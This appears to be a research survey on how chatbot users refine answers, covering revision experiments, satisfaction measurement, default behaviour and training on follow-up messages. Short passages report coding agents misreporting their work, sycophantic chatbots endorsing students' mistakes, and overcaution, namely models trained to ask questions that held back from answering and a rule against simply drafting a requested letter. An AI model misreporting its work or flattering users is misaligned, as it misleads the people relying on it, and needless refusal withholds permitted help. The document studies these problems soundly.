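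The choice of student explained at least 77% of the variation in gains, and the choice of teacher at most 12%, partly because the students ranged from 1 billion to 120 billion parameters. In 29% to 41% of comparisons, the teacher that was worse at solving the problems got better results from the student. A user may likewise be able to give useful feedback on a task they couldn't do themselves.

The first revision brought 31% to 58% of the total gain, and later ones brought progressively less.

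Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, found that "try again" works well only when the model can figure out what went wrong. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.6 that its program had failed, without saying why, its success rate within five attempts was 17 to 26 percentage points higher than with five fresh attempts. On questions that require specialist knowledge and have several marking criteria, the same kind of message raised the success rate by an average of only one percentage point across six models.

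For those questions, Yen and colleagues also measured how many of the requirements missed by the first answer a later answer met:

| What the model received | Missed requirements later met |
|---|---|
| Nothing, just fresh attempts | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the news that they had failed | 34.4% |
| A critique from a model that hadn't seen the marking criteria | 36.8% |
| A critique from a model that had seen them | 73.8% |

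The first three results are effectively the same. A detailed critique helped no more than a fresh attempt unless the critic knew what mattered. Asking a second chatbot to review a draft may therefore not help much if it doesn't know the user's criteria.

Developers may be able to make "try again" more useful. Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *DRIFT* that models trained only on single answers often repeat their mistakes when told "Incorrect, please try again". Their method trains a model on the final answers from such conversations and gives more weight to those that succeeded.

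### What if the feedback is perfect?

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models for texts that met fixed requirements, such as an exact word count or a ban on certain words, and allowed up to eight revisions. They used software to report every remaining fault exactly, because a vague or mistaken correction could cause a bad revision.

GPT-5.6 Sol eventually met all the requirements 99.8% of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so 99.0% of the time, but the weakest model, Qwen3 1.7B, did so only 17.4% of the time. Even the best models needed several rounds to hit an exact length while keeping certain words. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on this task rose from 5% for first drafts to 32% after one revision, 63% after two and 96% after four.

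In 79% to 90% of failed runs, depending on the type of requirement, the model repeated an earlier draft exactly at least once. On the length task, removing the earlier conversation but keeping the latest draft and its fault report made two small models much more likely to produce a new draft. Their final success rates rose by only 5 and 11 percentage points, so starting a new chat can stop the repetition without fixing the text.

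### How do revisions go wrong?

*In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a revision can fail. The model may make a correct part wrong, ignore the feedback, or make the requested correction and then introduce new errors further on.

One experiment used logic puzzles, where a program could check each cell of a grid and give the model the right value for up to four wrong cells at a time. Over ten turns, three small open models kept more than 90% of their correct cells from one answer to the next. But they became less likely to accept corrections, and by the end they fixed fewer than 10% of the errors that the feedback hadn't mentioned. Ignoring feedback was therefore a bigger problem in long conversations than damaging correct work.

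Newer models still make these mistakes. Yen and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to assess 842 revisions from coding, instruction-following and specialist knowledge tests. It judged that 44% addressed all the feedback, 34% addressed some and 22% addressed none. Some revisions that addressed all the feedback still failed because they broke a requirement the previous answer had met. This was most common in tasks with many requirements.

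In one example, GPT-5.2 was told to act as an adviser on side jobs and decline unrelated questions. When asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, it answered, and the feedback said it should have declined. Each revision continued the argument and changed only the side job it recommended, such as painting at live events or pet portraits. Gemini 3 Flash received the same kind of feedback and passed on its fourth attempt.

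### Should the user edit the text or describe the fault?

If a draft has one wrong sentence, the user can describe the mistake in a message or correct the sentence directly. Choi and colleagues tested a form of direct editing in which the user corrects the mistake, deletes any later text that depends on it, and has the model continue from there. This removes the mistake from the text the model works from.

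GPT-5 mini simulated the user and made the edits. In a third condition, the model received the edited text in an ordinary message, with the old conversation kept in context. The table shows the percentage of problems each model had solved after ten turns.

| Test and model | Fault described | Edited text sent in a message | Continued from edited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, Gemma 3 4B | 27.0 | 51.6 | 53.2 |
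| Science, Qwen2.5 7B | 46.0 | 61.1 | 69.1 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 3 4B | 82.8 | 84.6 | 87.6 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | 86.2 | 85.8 | 92.8 |

Continuing from the edited text worked best in every row. Most commercial providers don't offer this, but anyone can paste a corrected passage into a message. Doing so gave most of the benefit on the science questions but little or none on the mathematics problems.

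Some of the improvement may come from GPT-5 mini, a stronger model, writing part of the answer. But only 41% of its edits that Choi and colleagues checked on the mathematics test were appropriate, so a careful human editor might do better.

They also asked 15 researchers to refine summaries of papers they knew. The participants rated direct editing above sending messages on all five questions, and the biggest difference was in how tired they felt. After each message, they had to reread a whole new draft, and one complained that "previously accepted edits are undone". They rated a combination of the two methods highest. Messages worked well for reorganising a draft or when someone knew the effect they wanted but not the words, and direct editing worked well for final details. The study was small and used an open model, Gemma 3 27B.

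### Do these results apply to style?

Specific feedback probably works better than vague feedback for style too, but the percentages from these experiments don't apply. In most of them, a program or a checklist decided when an answer was right, and the conversation often stopped there. A writer asking for style changes has no such stopping point and can keep revising after the best draft. "Warmer" is also harder to act on than "12 words too long", because it doesn't specify how warm the text should be.

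Models can make unwanted changes when they revise prose. Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to improve particular parts of research abstracts, chosen to match edits that people had made. The models often changed more than the part they were asked to improve. An explicit limit on the size of the edit helped, but the models' changes were still broader than people's.

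Da Silva and colleagues also had the models revise 90 whole abstracts, half written by people and half by AI. They scored the results with software that measures qualities such as sentence structure and how well ideas connect. Abstracts that started in the bottom half on a given quality rose from about the 27th percentile to the 47th on average. Those in the top half mostly stayed the same, except that their coherence fell by about 14 percentile points.

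Part of this pattern could be statistical, since almost any rewriting would tend to move extreme scores towards the middle. But that wouldn't explain why the weak abstracts gained so much more than the strong ones lost. Asking a model to "make it better" may therefore be reasonable when a draft is poor but risky when it is already good.

### Does revision make prose more generic?

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 polish 50 machine learning abstracts ten times each. They measured the share of characters that changed in each round and found that the average closely followed a simple curve:

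$$\text{change in round } t+1 \approx 0.0585\,e^{-0.923t} + 0.007$$

The changes shrink from about 6.6% in the first round of revision to 3.0% in the second and 1.6% in the third, then level off at around 0.7%. By then the model is mostly adjusting punctuation and minor phrasing, so a writer gains little from asking for a fifth revision.

When Gemini 3.5 Flash compared versions of ten abstracts, it always chose the final one over the original and the first revision. This doesn't show that human readers would agree, because Gemini may favor the same kind of writing as GPT-5.5. Wu and colleagues compared each abstract only with other versions of itself, so they didn't test whether different abstracts became more alike.

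van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, did compare different texts. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each revised 300 personal stories, and van Nuenen measured 13 features of the writing. All three models changed every feature in the same direction. They used fewer contractions and fewer words such as "I" and "my", along with longer words and a more varied vocabulary. The same thing happened when the prompt said only to "rewrite" the story, without asking for an improvement.

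The stories also became more alike in style. A program that used only style to match each revised story to its original was right 14.3% of the time for GPT-5.4 and hardly more often than chance for the other two models.

Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by 32%, but the models still changed the text in the same direction. The instruction was better at stopping them from adding dramatic flourishes than at keeping the contractions and first-person words that models tend to remove. A user could name those features in the prompt, although van Nuenen didn't test this.

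People and models seem to revise differently. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* compares how they revised the same essays. Models changed the meaning more than people did, and mostly in the same direction, while people's changes went in varied directions.

These studies of similarity between texts cover only one revision, so they don't show whether repeated requests make different drafts converge further. If stories follow the same pattern as Wu and colleagues' abstracts, the first request for improvement probably causes most of the change.

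## How do users respond to first answers, and what satisfies them?

Just over half of users' follow-up messages ask for something new, and about a third ask for changes or more detail. Users rarely praise an answer or click a rating button, so companies mostly have to guess who is satisfied. Satisfaction is also a poor guide to quality. In one experiment, students rated a chatbot that confirmed their mistakes about as helpful as one that corrected them.

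### What do people type next?

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, sorted user messages from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. They had GPT-4o put each message into one of five groups:

| Type of message | Share of all messages | Share of follow-ups | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 27.1% | – | A request for 20 summer camp themes |
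| New request | 40.4% | 55% | A different phrase to translate |
| Retry with feedback | 26.5% | 36% | "give me 20 more make them creative" |
| Retry without feedback | 4.8% | 7% | "give me 20 more" |
| Praise | 1.3% | 2% | "Thank you" |

These figures cover only conversations with at least one follow-up, so they leave out people who read one answer and left. This is consistent with the share of first requests, which implies an average of about 3.7 user messages per conversation, compared with 2.5 turns in WildChat as a whole. Most of the conversations are with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Jin and colleagues expect the shares to change as models improve.

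The 26.5% isn't a failure rate, because GPT-4o was given the first request and the later message but not the answer between them, and it labeled almost any message on the same subject a retry with feedback. One user asked what wearing a hood meant in a fictional world, then asked how that world's social classes saw the custom. GPT-4o labeled this a retry, though it looks like ordinary curiosity. The figure probably also misses some people who didn't like the answer, because heavily reworded versions of the first request were counted as "new request".

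After the fifth turn, retries with feedback made up 83% of user messages. That category is broadly defined, but long conversations still seem to be mostly about one task rather than unrelated questions.

Counts like these also miss people who give up on a chat and try again in a new one. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, studied a year of ChatGPT histories from 36 undergraduates, with 10,536 messages. The students dealt with poor answers by rephrasing, adding context or restarting. A restart appears in the logs as a first request, even though Laban and colleagues recommend restarting when a conversation has gone wrong.

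### How common is refinement?

Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) counted conversations instead of messages. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 to check 9,830 Claude conversations from one week in January 2026 for 11 behaviours it associates with skilled use, such as stating a goal or checking a fact. In 85.7% of the conversations, the user refined the work instead of accepting the first response and moving on to a new task.

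Anthropic sampled only conversations with several exchanges, so its 85.7% figure for refinement doesn't apply to all use. Among Google developers using a coding assistant, about a third of conversations ended after one message. If the same were true of Claude, and none of those one-message conversations included refinement, the overall share would be about 57%. The real figure could be higher or lower.

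The index and the WildChat counts look very different but are compatible, because one refining message is enough for a whole conversation to qualify. If each follow-up independently has a 36% chance of being a retry with feedback, the chance that a conversation with four follow-ups contains at least one is

$$1-(1-0.36)^4 \approx 83\%$$

Conversations with refinement contained 2.67 of the other behaviours on average, compared with 1.33 in the rest. Users in those conversations were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to point out missing context. Anthropic therefore advises people to treat a first response as a starting point.

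These are correlations, though the advice may still be good. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know whether one behaviour causes another. A longer conversation gives someone more chances to do everything on the list. Careful people may both refine and check, and difficult tasks may call for both.

Users gave more direction but checked less when Claude produced a finished artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool, which it did in 12.3% of the conversations. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 13.4 points more likely to provide examples. But they were 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning.

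Polished work may look as if it needs no checking, or people may check it elsewhere, by running the code or showing the document to a colleague. Anthropic could see only what they typed to Claude.

### How do researchers measure satisfaction?

There are three common methods, each with an obvious weakness:

| Method | What the user does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | Scores an answer, often from 1 to 5 | Usually requires recruited participants |
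| Thumbs up or down | Clicks a button | Few people bother |
| Inference from the next message | Nothing extra | People don't always write what they feel |

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) compared the last two using logs from Google's internal coding assistant. Over nine weeks, 372 developers had about 6,300 conversations, with about 36,000 turns. They clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on only 0.6% of turns. Users of an older chatbot, described in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), clicked more often, with thumbs up on 2.6% of replies and thumbs down on 2.2%, but 69% of them never clicked either.

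Nam and colleagues then had Gemini 1.5 Flash judge the sentiment of each message that followed an answer. About 7% of all turns were negative, 1% were positive and 75% were neutral. The rest were first messages. This gave them feedback on about 13 times as many turns as the thumbs ratings did. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and their labels matched the model's 75% of the time.

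Users have more reason to complain than to give thanks, because a complaint can get them a better answer. The ratio of seven complaints to one compliment therefore doesn't mean that the developers disliked the assistant. Jin and colleagues similarly suggest that praise is rare in WildChat because satisfied users often just leave.

Developers whose messages were more positive in the first four weeks of the comparison were slightly more likely to use the assistant in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, so sentiment accounted for about 2% of the variation in who returned.

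### Does silence mean approval?

A company that counts the lack of a complaint as success will miss some dissatisfied users. People leave when they give up as well as when they are satisfied, and many who stay don't mention that they are unhappy.

In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested how well software could detect dissatisfaction from what users wrote. They used 107 English conversations in which users had marked the ChatGPT answers they found dissatisfying. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came straight after one of these answers.

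The researchers tested a range of detectors meant to flag user messages that follow a disliked answer. Each detector's score was roughly the share of its flagged messages that did follow one, averaged over stricter and looser settings. Random guessing would score 17.8% and a perfect detector 100%. The best detector scored 33.2%, and GPT-5.1 scored 25.9% when it was given only the user's message.

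Even the 33.2% depends less on users' wording than it might seem. One small model detected dissatisfaction nearly as well from ChatGPT's answer alone (32.0%) as from the user's message alone (33.1%).

It can be hard to tell from a follow-up message whether the user disliked the previous answer. One user asked for a bio for an Apple Watch shop's Instagram account, disliked the result and replied "SHORTER", which is fairly clear. Another was collecting unusual uses for a brick and asked for "10 more", then "5 more". The user had marked the answer before "5 more" as dissatisfying, but someone enjoying the list could have sent the same message. Some very similar messages in the dataset followed disliked answers and others didn't.

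The dataset was built around conversations with answers that users disliked, so the 17.8% shouldn't be read as ChatGPT's failure rate. The dataset also leaves out users who got a bad answer and left without replying, because it contains only follow-up messages.

Asking users to rate each answer avoids that problem. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used ratings from 115 Chinese speakers who had planned recipes, gifts, trips or courses of study with an AI assistant. After each conversation, the participants scored each answer from 1 to 5. A score of 3 meant that the answer gave them some ideas but not enough detail.

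Of the 8,060 answers they scored, 1,261 (15.6%) got 3 or lower. That is about twice the share of negative messages at Google and seven times the share of thumbs down in the 2023 chatbot. The comparison is rough because the people and tasks were different, but it suggests that many disappointing answers get no complaints.

Suppose users dislike 15 of every 100 answers and complain about six of those. The other 94 answers still include nine that users dislike. If a user doesn't complain, the chance that they disliked the answer falls from 15% to about 10%, which is useful evidence but doesn't show that they approved of it.

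People can be restrained even when they have caught a chatbot making a mistake. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examines users' messages after a coding agent had misreported its work. Of 849 messages, 51.2% were neutral in tone and 40.3% expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 17.9% in a comparison sample. Some of the dissatisfied messages were also useful bug reports, such as one from a user who had rebuilt the program, tried it on new data and found it "broken still".

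### What do users want from an answer?

Jin and colleagues also used WildChat to infer what kinds of answers 5,000 users preferred. The majority preferences look a lot like a chatbot's default style:

| Quality | More common preference | Less common preference | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Expert: 59.8% | Beginner: 24.1% | 16.1% |
| Length | Full: 49.9% | Concise: 36.0% | 14.1% |
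| Tone | Serious: 84.5% | Casual: 4.9% | 10.6% |
| Structure | Structured: 77.1% | Free-form: 9.1% | 13.8% |

The most popular options in the four rows are expert, full, serious and structured. But if the four preferences were independent, only about 19% of users would want all four. Including people with no clear preference on one or more of them raises this to about 42%. So a developer could choose the most popular option in every row and still produce an answer that most users would change in some way.

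These preferences were inferred from the messages people sent, and nobody asked the users whether the inferences were right. For example, someone who mostly asks for help with cover letters will seem to like a serious tone, whether or not they do.

The ratings Wang and colleagues used are better evidence of how much users differ. They asked a fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, to predict each person's scores. When it judged answers by general standards, its predictions correlated with the real scores at only 0.13 to 0.21. Copying the score the same person had given in a similar earlier exchange did better, at 0.33. With a summary of the person's past ratings and requirements, Qwen3-8B reached 0.36.

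Part of this comes from how people use a rating scale, since one person's 4 may be another's 5. Either way, a judge without information about the user predicts that user's satisfaction poorly. A stronger model might do better without the user's history, but Wang and colleagues gave the general standards only to Qwen3-8B.

The type of task matters too. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 378 programming conversations from WildChat and a similar collection. Users seemed more satisfied with factual questions and algorithm design than with requests to improve existing code or build something to a specification. They also seemed less satisfied as conversations got longer and focused more on fixing errors. The researchers judged satisfaction from the transcripts, so small differences are hard to trust given the results on detecting satisfaction.

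Google's logs show the same pattern with conversation length. Conversations with negative sentiment averaged about ten turns, positive ones six and neutral ones four. People whose first answer works have no reason to keep sending messages, so this doesn't mean that follow-ups make people unhappy.

### Can people be satisfied with bad help?

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested this with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of being useful. They recruited 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning but weren't experts. Each student tried to fix two faulty machine learning programs, one with a chatbot that went along with their mistaken ideas and the other with one that usually corrected them. The researchers varied the order and which chatbot went with which program.

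The students achieved an average of 49.3% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the corrective chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one. The latter was not significantly different from no improvement. Results varied a great deal between students, but the difference between the chatbots was significant (p = 0.003).

The students asked the two chatbots similar numbers of mistaken questions and relied on their advice about equally often, but the advice differed. One student asked the sycophantic chatbot about a problem that the program didn't have, got code to solve it, and spent several messages trying to make the code run. The student said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

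Even so, the students' ratings of the chatbots for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment didn't differ significantly. In interviews, only seven of the 24 students described a difference related to sycophancy. Five noticed another difference, such as tone or formatting, and 12 noticed none. Some who had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot blamed their own questions.

The students did notice some difference, though. They gave the corrective chatbot higher scores for suggesting alternative ideas, and felt more engaged and more confident that they had improved the program. A company might therefore learn more by asking "Did this solve your problem?" than by asking "Was this helpful?" With 24 people, the study could easily have missed a small difference in the other ratings.

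The size of the benefit probably doesn't carry over to ordinary chatbots. A separate model with access to the solutions identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to the corrective version of the chatbot, whereas most chatbots would have to recognise the mistakes themselves.

Satisfaction can mislead developers in the same way. According to Bo and colleagues, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic, and attributed the problem to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

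### Do fuller requests make people more satisfied?

No experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to write short or full prompts, or to accept or revise a first answer, and then compared their satisfaction. Controlled tests show that added detail and specific feedback often improve answers, but models or programs did most of the scoring. Logs can't show whether fuller prompts or revisions make people more satisfied, because people choose when to write more.

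The closest experiment tests a chatbot that asks for missing details. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip to New York. An assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before recommending a plan, and gave the other half a plan straight away. Each person saw three plans, and two of them broke one of the stated requirements.

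People who had answered the questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also checked less:

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the plan | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

One task was to choose a smart lock that could be installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it themselves, then recommend a self-install lock that would take two weeks to arrive. The recommendation fits the preference the user just stated, which could make the missed deadline easy to overlook.

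Some of the extra acceptance is reasonable, because the plans matched the answers people had given. People who got no questions received a random choice between the options, so they had more reason to ask for changes, even to a plan with a fault they hadn't noticed. When Zheng and colleagues looked only at the faulty paragraph of each plan, people accepted it 66% of the time if they had been asked questions and 57% if they hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

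A comparison among the people who answered questions is more convincing. They accepted 60% of plans when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was in a part the assistant hadn't asked about. They also correctly described the fault less often when the assistant had asked about that part, in 23% of cases compared with 37%. Being asked about the installation seems to have reassured people that the assistant had dealt with it properly.

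This doesn't show what would happen if people wrote fuller prompts on their own. Writing out your requirements might remind you to check them. It also takes more effort than choosing between two options, which could make getting a better answer less satisfying.

*Feedback by Design* (2026) compares ChatGPT with FeedbackGPT, an interface that let people comment on particular passages, mark parts as good or bad and get help rewording their requests. With FeedbackGPT, people's feedback was more specific and more closely tied to their goals. But they rated their productivity almost the same with both, at 3.65 for FeedbackGPT and 3.63 for ChatGPT, and their ratings of the output weren't significantly higher either. The researchers attribute this to the extra mental work of giving better feedback.

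## What do defaults and corrections show about alignment with one user?

When one more sentence from the user turns a poor answer into a good one, the model could usually do the task but had guessed wrong about the user. But users correct only the faults they notice, so an uncorrected answer may still suit them badly, especially if they are new to the subject. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules on when their models should guess and when they should ask. Developers can also train models on users' reactions, although this helped make one version of GPT-4o sycophantic.

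### What can a user want?

Alignment usually means getting an AI system to act on the goals and values that people intend it to have. In a single conversation, an answer is aligned if it gives this user what they want, within limits set by others, such as the company that runs the chatbot.

A user can want several things at once. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives the example of someone who is fed up with their job and asks for help with a resignation letter. They plan to quit the next day and want the letter to be professional but show that they are tired of missing out on promotions. They have already told the chatbot that they are saving for a home and want a stable income.

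| What the user wants | In this example | What would serve it |
|---|---|---|
| Literal request | A resignation letter | Any standard letter |
| Immediate wish | A polite letter that mentions the promotions | A letter written for this situation |
| Longer purpose | Perhaps a job with better prospects | Advice on finding one |
| Interests | Enough income to buy the home | A warning about quitting with no other job |

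OpenAI prefers a response that mentions the savings goal and suggests other options before drafting anything. It considers simply supplying the letter a violation.

That seems too cautious, because a draft doesn't commit the user to anything. OpenAI's milder general rule is that the model should briefly point out a possible conflict with the user's long-term goals, then respect their decision.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave, gives more weight to the immediate wish. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still attempt the fix the user asked for. By the same reasoning, Claude would mention the savings in a sentence or two and write the letter.

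A model can also misjudge a user's immediate wish. Askell and Carlsmith point out that someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, and that someone who asks for help with an essay's flow probably doesn't want its content changed. Da Silva and colleagues found that models often change the content anyway when asked for limited edits to research abstracts.

### Was the model able all along?

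Liu and colleagues separate understanding a request from carrying it out. They write the probability of a response $R$ after a conversation $C$ as

$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_I P(R \mid I)\,P(I \mid C)$$

Each $I$ is something the user might intend. $P(I \mid C)$ is the probability that the model interprets the conversation $C$ as expressing $I$, and $P(R \mid I)$ is the probability of the response $R$ given that interpretation.

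Suppose a model writes a good handout 90% of the time when it guesses correctly who will read it, and never when it guesses wrong. If it guesses correctly 40% of the time, it succeeds 36% of the time. If a sentence about the readers in the prompt raised correct guesses to 95%, the model would succeed 85.5% of the time, with no change in its writing ability.

Sargent's message to Sam fits this explanation well. GPT-6 could easily write that work had run late, but it didn't have that information until Sargent provided it.

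Other corrections do checking that the model should have done itself. On RefineBench, showing Gemini 2.5 Pro the marking criteria gave most of the benefit of full feedback. The rest came from telling it which criteria its answer had missed, because it had failed to identify them itself. This weakness in checking would remain even if the model understood the user perfectly.

A correction also gives the model another attempt, which might have succeeded without any new information. Laban and colleagues found that GPT-4o did worse when the user restated every detail at the end of a conversation than when a similar list opened a new one. This contradicts the equation's assumption that the conversation stops mattering once the intention is clear.

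A user can test the explanation by adding the missing wish, such as "for second-year students", to the original request and sending it in several new chats. The addition should describe what the user wants without pointing out mistakes in the earlier answer. If most of the new answers are good, the model could do the task but lacked information about the user.

A default answer that the user has to correct may still have been a reasonable first guess. OpenAI tells its models to assume goals and preferences like those of an "average, reasonable human being". A model that follows this rule perfectly can still give the wrong answer to someone with unusual needs.

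When a model has to guess what a user means, it can at least tell them what it guessed. If someone asks about popular colleges in Rochester, OpenAI wants the model to answer for Rochester, New York, and invite the user to say if they meant another Rochester. A user who meant the one in Minnesota can then correct the model in a few words.

### Who notices a wrong guess?

Someone who asks for a text cancelling on Sam can see at once that it gives no reason, but someone who sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for can't tell whether the model read the label correctly as "ibuprofen". OpenAI uses the pill bottle as an example of when the model should ask for clarification.

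Defaults therefore have the most influence over people who know least about the subject. A tax adviser would probably notice an answer based on the wrong country's rules, but someone filing their first return might follow it. The students Bo and colleagues studied rarely noticed when a chatbot went along with their mistakes. A company that judged its default by how often people corrected it would get the least feedback on the mistakes that users find hardest to spot.

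One reply is that people can learn a fixed default and override it when it doesn't suit them. OpenAI makes this argument for written defaults, which let people predict a model's behaviour without writing full instructions each time. A default that adapted to every hint could be harder to learn, because users wouldn't know which hint had changed the answer.

But OpenAI changes its defaults often. Its *Model Release Notes* describe five updates to the style of ChatGPT's Instant models between January and May 2026. The company made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational on January 22 and gave it a more measured tone 19 days later. Updates to later models reduced caveats, teaser phrases such as "If you want…" and long bulleted answers.

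Some changes are harder to see. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers at two settings and accidentally reduced it at a third, called Extended. It restored the Extended setting on February 4, more than three weeks later.

Defaults also differ between model generations. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as concise and direct by default, but tells developers that GPT-6 Astra tends to give detailed, formatted answers. Many of these changes may be improvements, but they weaken the argument that users can learn what to expect.

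Predictable defaults help most with features that people can see, such as length and bullet points. A beginner can learn that a chatbot writes too much and ask for less, but even if its defaults never changed, they wouldn't find out that it had assumed the wrong country.

### What rules have developers written?

OpenAI relies heavily on specific rules and examples, while Anthropic generally prefers to describe values and leave more to Claude's judgement. Their guidance on ordinary requests is still similar in many ways:

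| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Thorough enough to be useful, without redundant text; shorter for chat and simple questions | Get the content right first, then the form; leave out needless warnings |
| Style | Professional and friendly, like a colleague; no clichés | Follow standards the user would expect but might not mention |
| Guessing | Assume an average, reasonable person and state assumptions where useful | Choose the most plausible interpretation, neither too literal nor too liberal |
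| Asking | Weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question | Ask if the request is genuinely ambiguous, but not more than necessary |
| What users can change | Tone and style with a hint; truthfulness only with an explicit instruction; fundamental safety rules not at all | Decisions about their own lives and work, even if Claude disagrees |

OpenAI has updated the Model Spec since October 2025, most recently in August 2026, but the changes it announced mostly concern other matters, such as teenage users. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that their models don't always behave as their documents describe.

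OpenAI's rules discourage generic answers. In one example, a user wants a witty name for a podcast about property in Las Vegas. OpenAI counts "vegas living" as a violation because the idea is common or clichéd. The preferred response offers three names, including "The House Always Wins".

This rule applies to one conversation at a time, so it can't prevent repetition across users. A model could suggest "The House Always Wins" to everyone who asked, and each answer would look witty on its own. A developer would have to compare answers from many conversations to detect the problem.

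ChatGPT users can also choose a base style and tone in the Personalization menu and adjust characteristics such as warmth and emoji use. These settings save people from repeating the same instructions, but preferences can depend on the task. Jin and colleagues found that some users wanted step-by-step reasoning in mathematics but quick takeaways in everyday advice, so one setting for length or detail wouldn't suit both.

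### When is a question worth asking?

A clarifying question costs the user some time, while a wrong guess may cost nothing, a quick correction or much more. Suppose that

- $p$ is the chance that the model guesses wrong
- $d$ is the chance that the user notices
- $k$ is the cost of correcting the answer
- $L$ is the cost of acting on it without noticing
- $c$ is the cost of answering a question.

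If the question would remove the uncertainty, it is worth asking when

$$c < p\,[\,d\,k + (1-d)\,L\,]$$

Suppose the model has a 40% chance of guessing wrong, correcting the answer takes one minute, and acting on a wrong answer wastes 30 minutes. An expert who notices 95% of wrong guesses loses an average of 0.98 minutes per guess, while a beginner who notices half of them loses 6.2 minutes. If the model instead asks a question that takes one minute to answer, the expert loses slightly more time than with a guess, but the beginner loses much less.

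Beginners may also be less able to answer clarifying questions. Someone who doesn't know that tax rules depend on residency may not know their residency status either. A useful question would have to be about something they do know, such as where they lived that year.

OpenAI wants the model to look for missing information in the conversation or other sources before asking the user. In most cases, it should then attempt the task and say what other information would help. But when a user asks who is on the Giants' roster, the model should ask which team they mean, unless its memory shows that they support the San Francisco Giants. If a developer's program will use the answer directly, the model shouldn't ask, because there may be nobody to reply.

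OpenAI makes an exception when a user asks for help writing a Valentine's card to their husband. It wants the model to ask about the tone and any special memories, because "a completely generic card would not really advance the conversation". But when a user wants a post advertising a Mother's Day discount, OpenAI prefers a response that supplies three versions and then asks about the brand. The model could do the same with the card, offering a sweet draft and a funny one for the user to react to while still asking for a memory to include.

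A model can also make a wrong guess easier to undo. For example, OpenAI suggests that a model asked to delete old promotional emails should archive them instead, so that the user can recover anything they need.

Experiments on clarifying questions have had mixed results. Chen, Wu and Leskovec trained Llama 3.1 8B to ask for missing details, which raised its score, but models trained this way held back from answering too often. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who answered questions were more satisfied but accepted more faulty plans. Asking a question can therefore improve a model's guess at what the user wants, but it can also make the user less likely to check that guess.

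Liu and colleagues add that people usually expect an immediate answer, even a provisional one, and repeated questions conflict with that expectation. This is a reason for a model to ask only about the detail most likely to change its answer.

### Training on what users type next

If many people ask for the same kind of correction, a developer can use their messages to change the default. A request for more statistics, for example, is more useful than a thumbs-down because it shows how to improve the answer, not only that someone disliked it.

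Jin and colleagues developed a training method based on such messages and tested it on Llama 3.1 8B. It has five steps:

1. Find messages in WildChat in which a user wanted the previous answer changed.
2. Have the model rewrite that answer using the message.
3. Summarise the user's preferences from their past conversations. This summary is called a persona.
4. Discard low-quality examples, including rewrites that a reward model scores below the original after taking the persona into account.
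5. Use DPO to train the model to prefer the rewrite to the original, with the persona in its input.

For a conversation $x$, a persona $p$, a rewrite $y^+$ and an original answer $y^-$, training maximises the average of

$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x,p)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x,p)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The expression increases as training makes the rewrite more likely, relative to the original, than it was under the starting model. Because the persona is part of the input, the model can learn to give different answers to different people.

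Many requests have no follow-up message to learn from. For these, Jin and colleagues generated 64 answers, scored them with a reward model given the persona, and trained the chat model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest.

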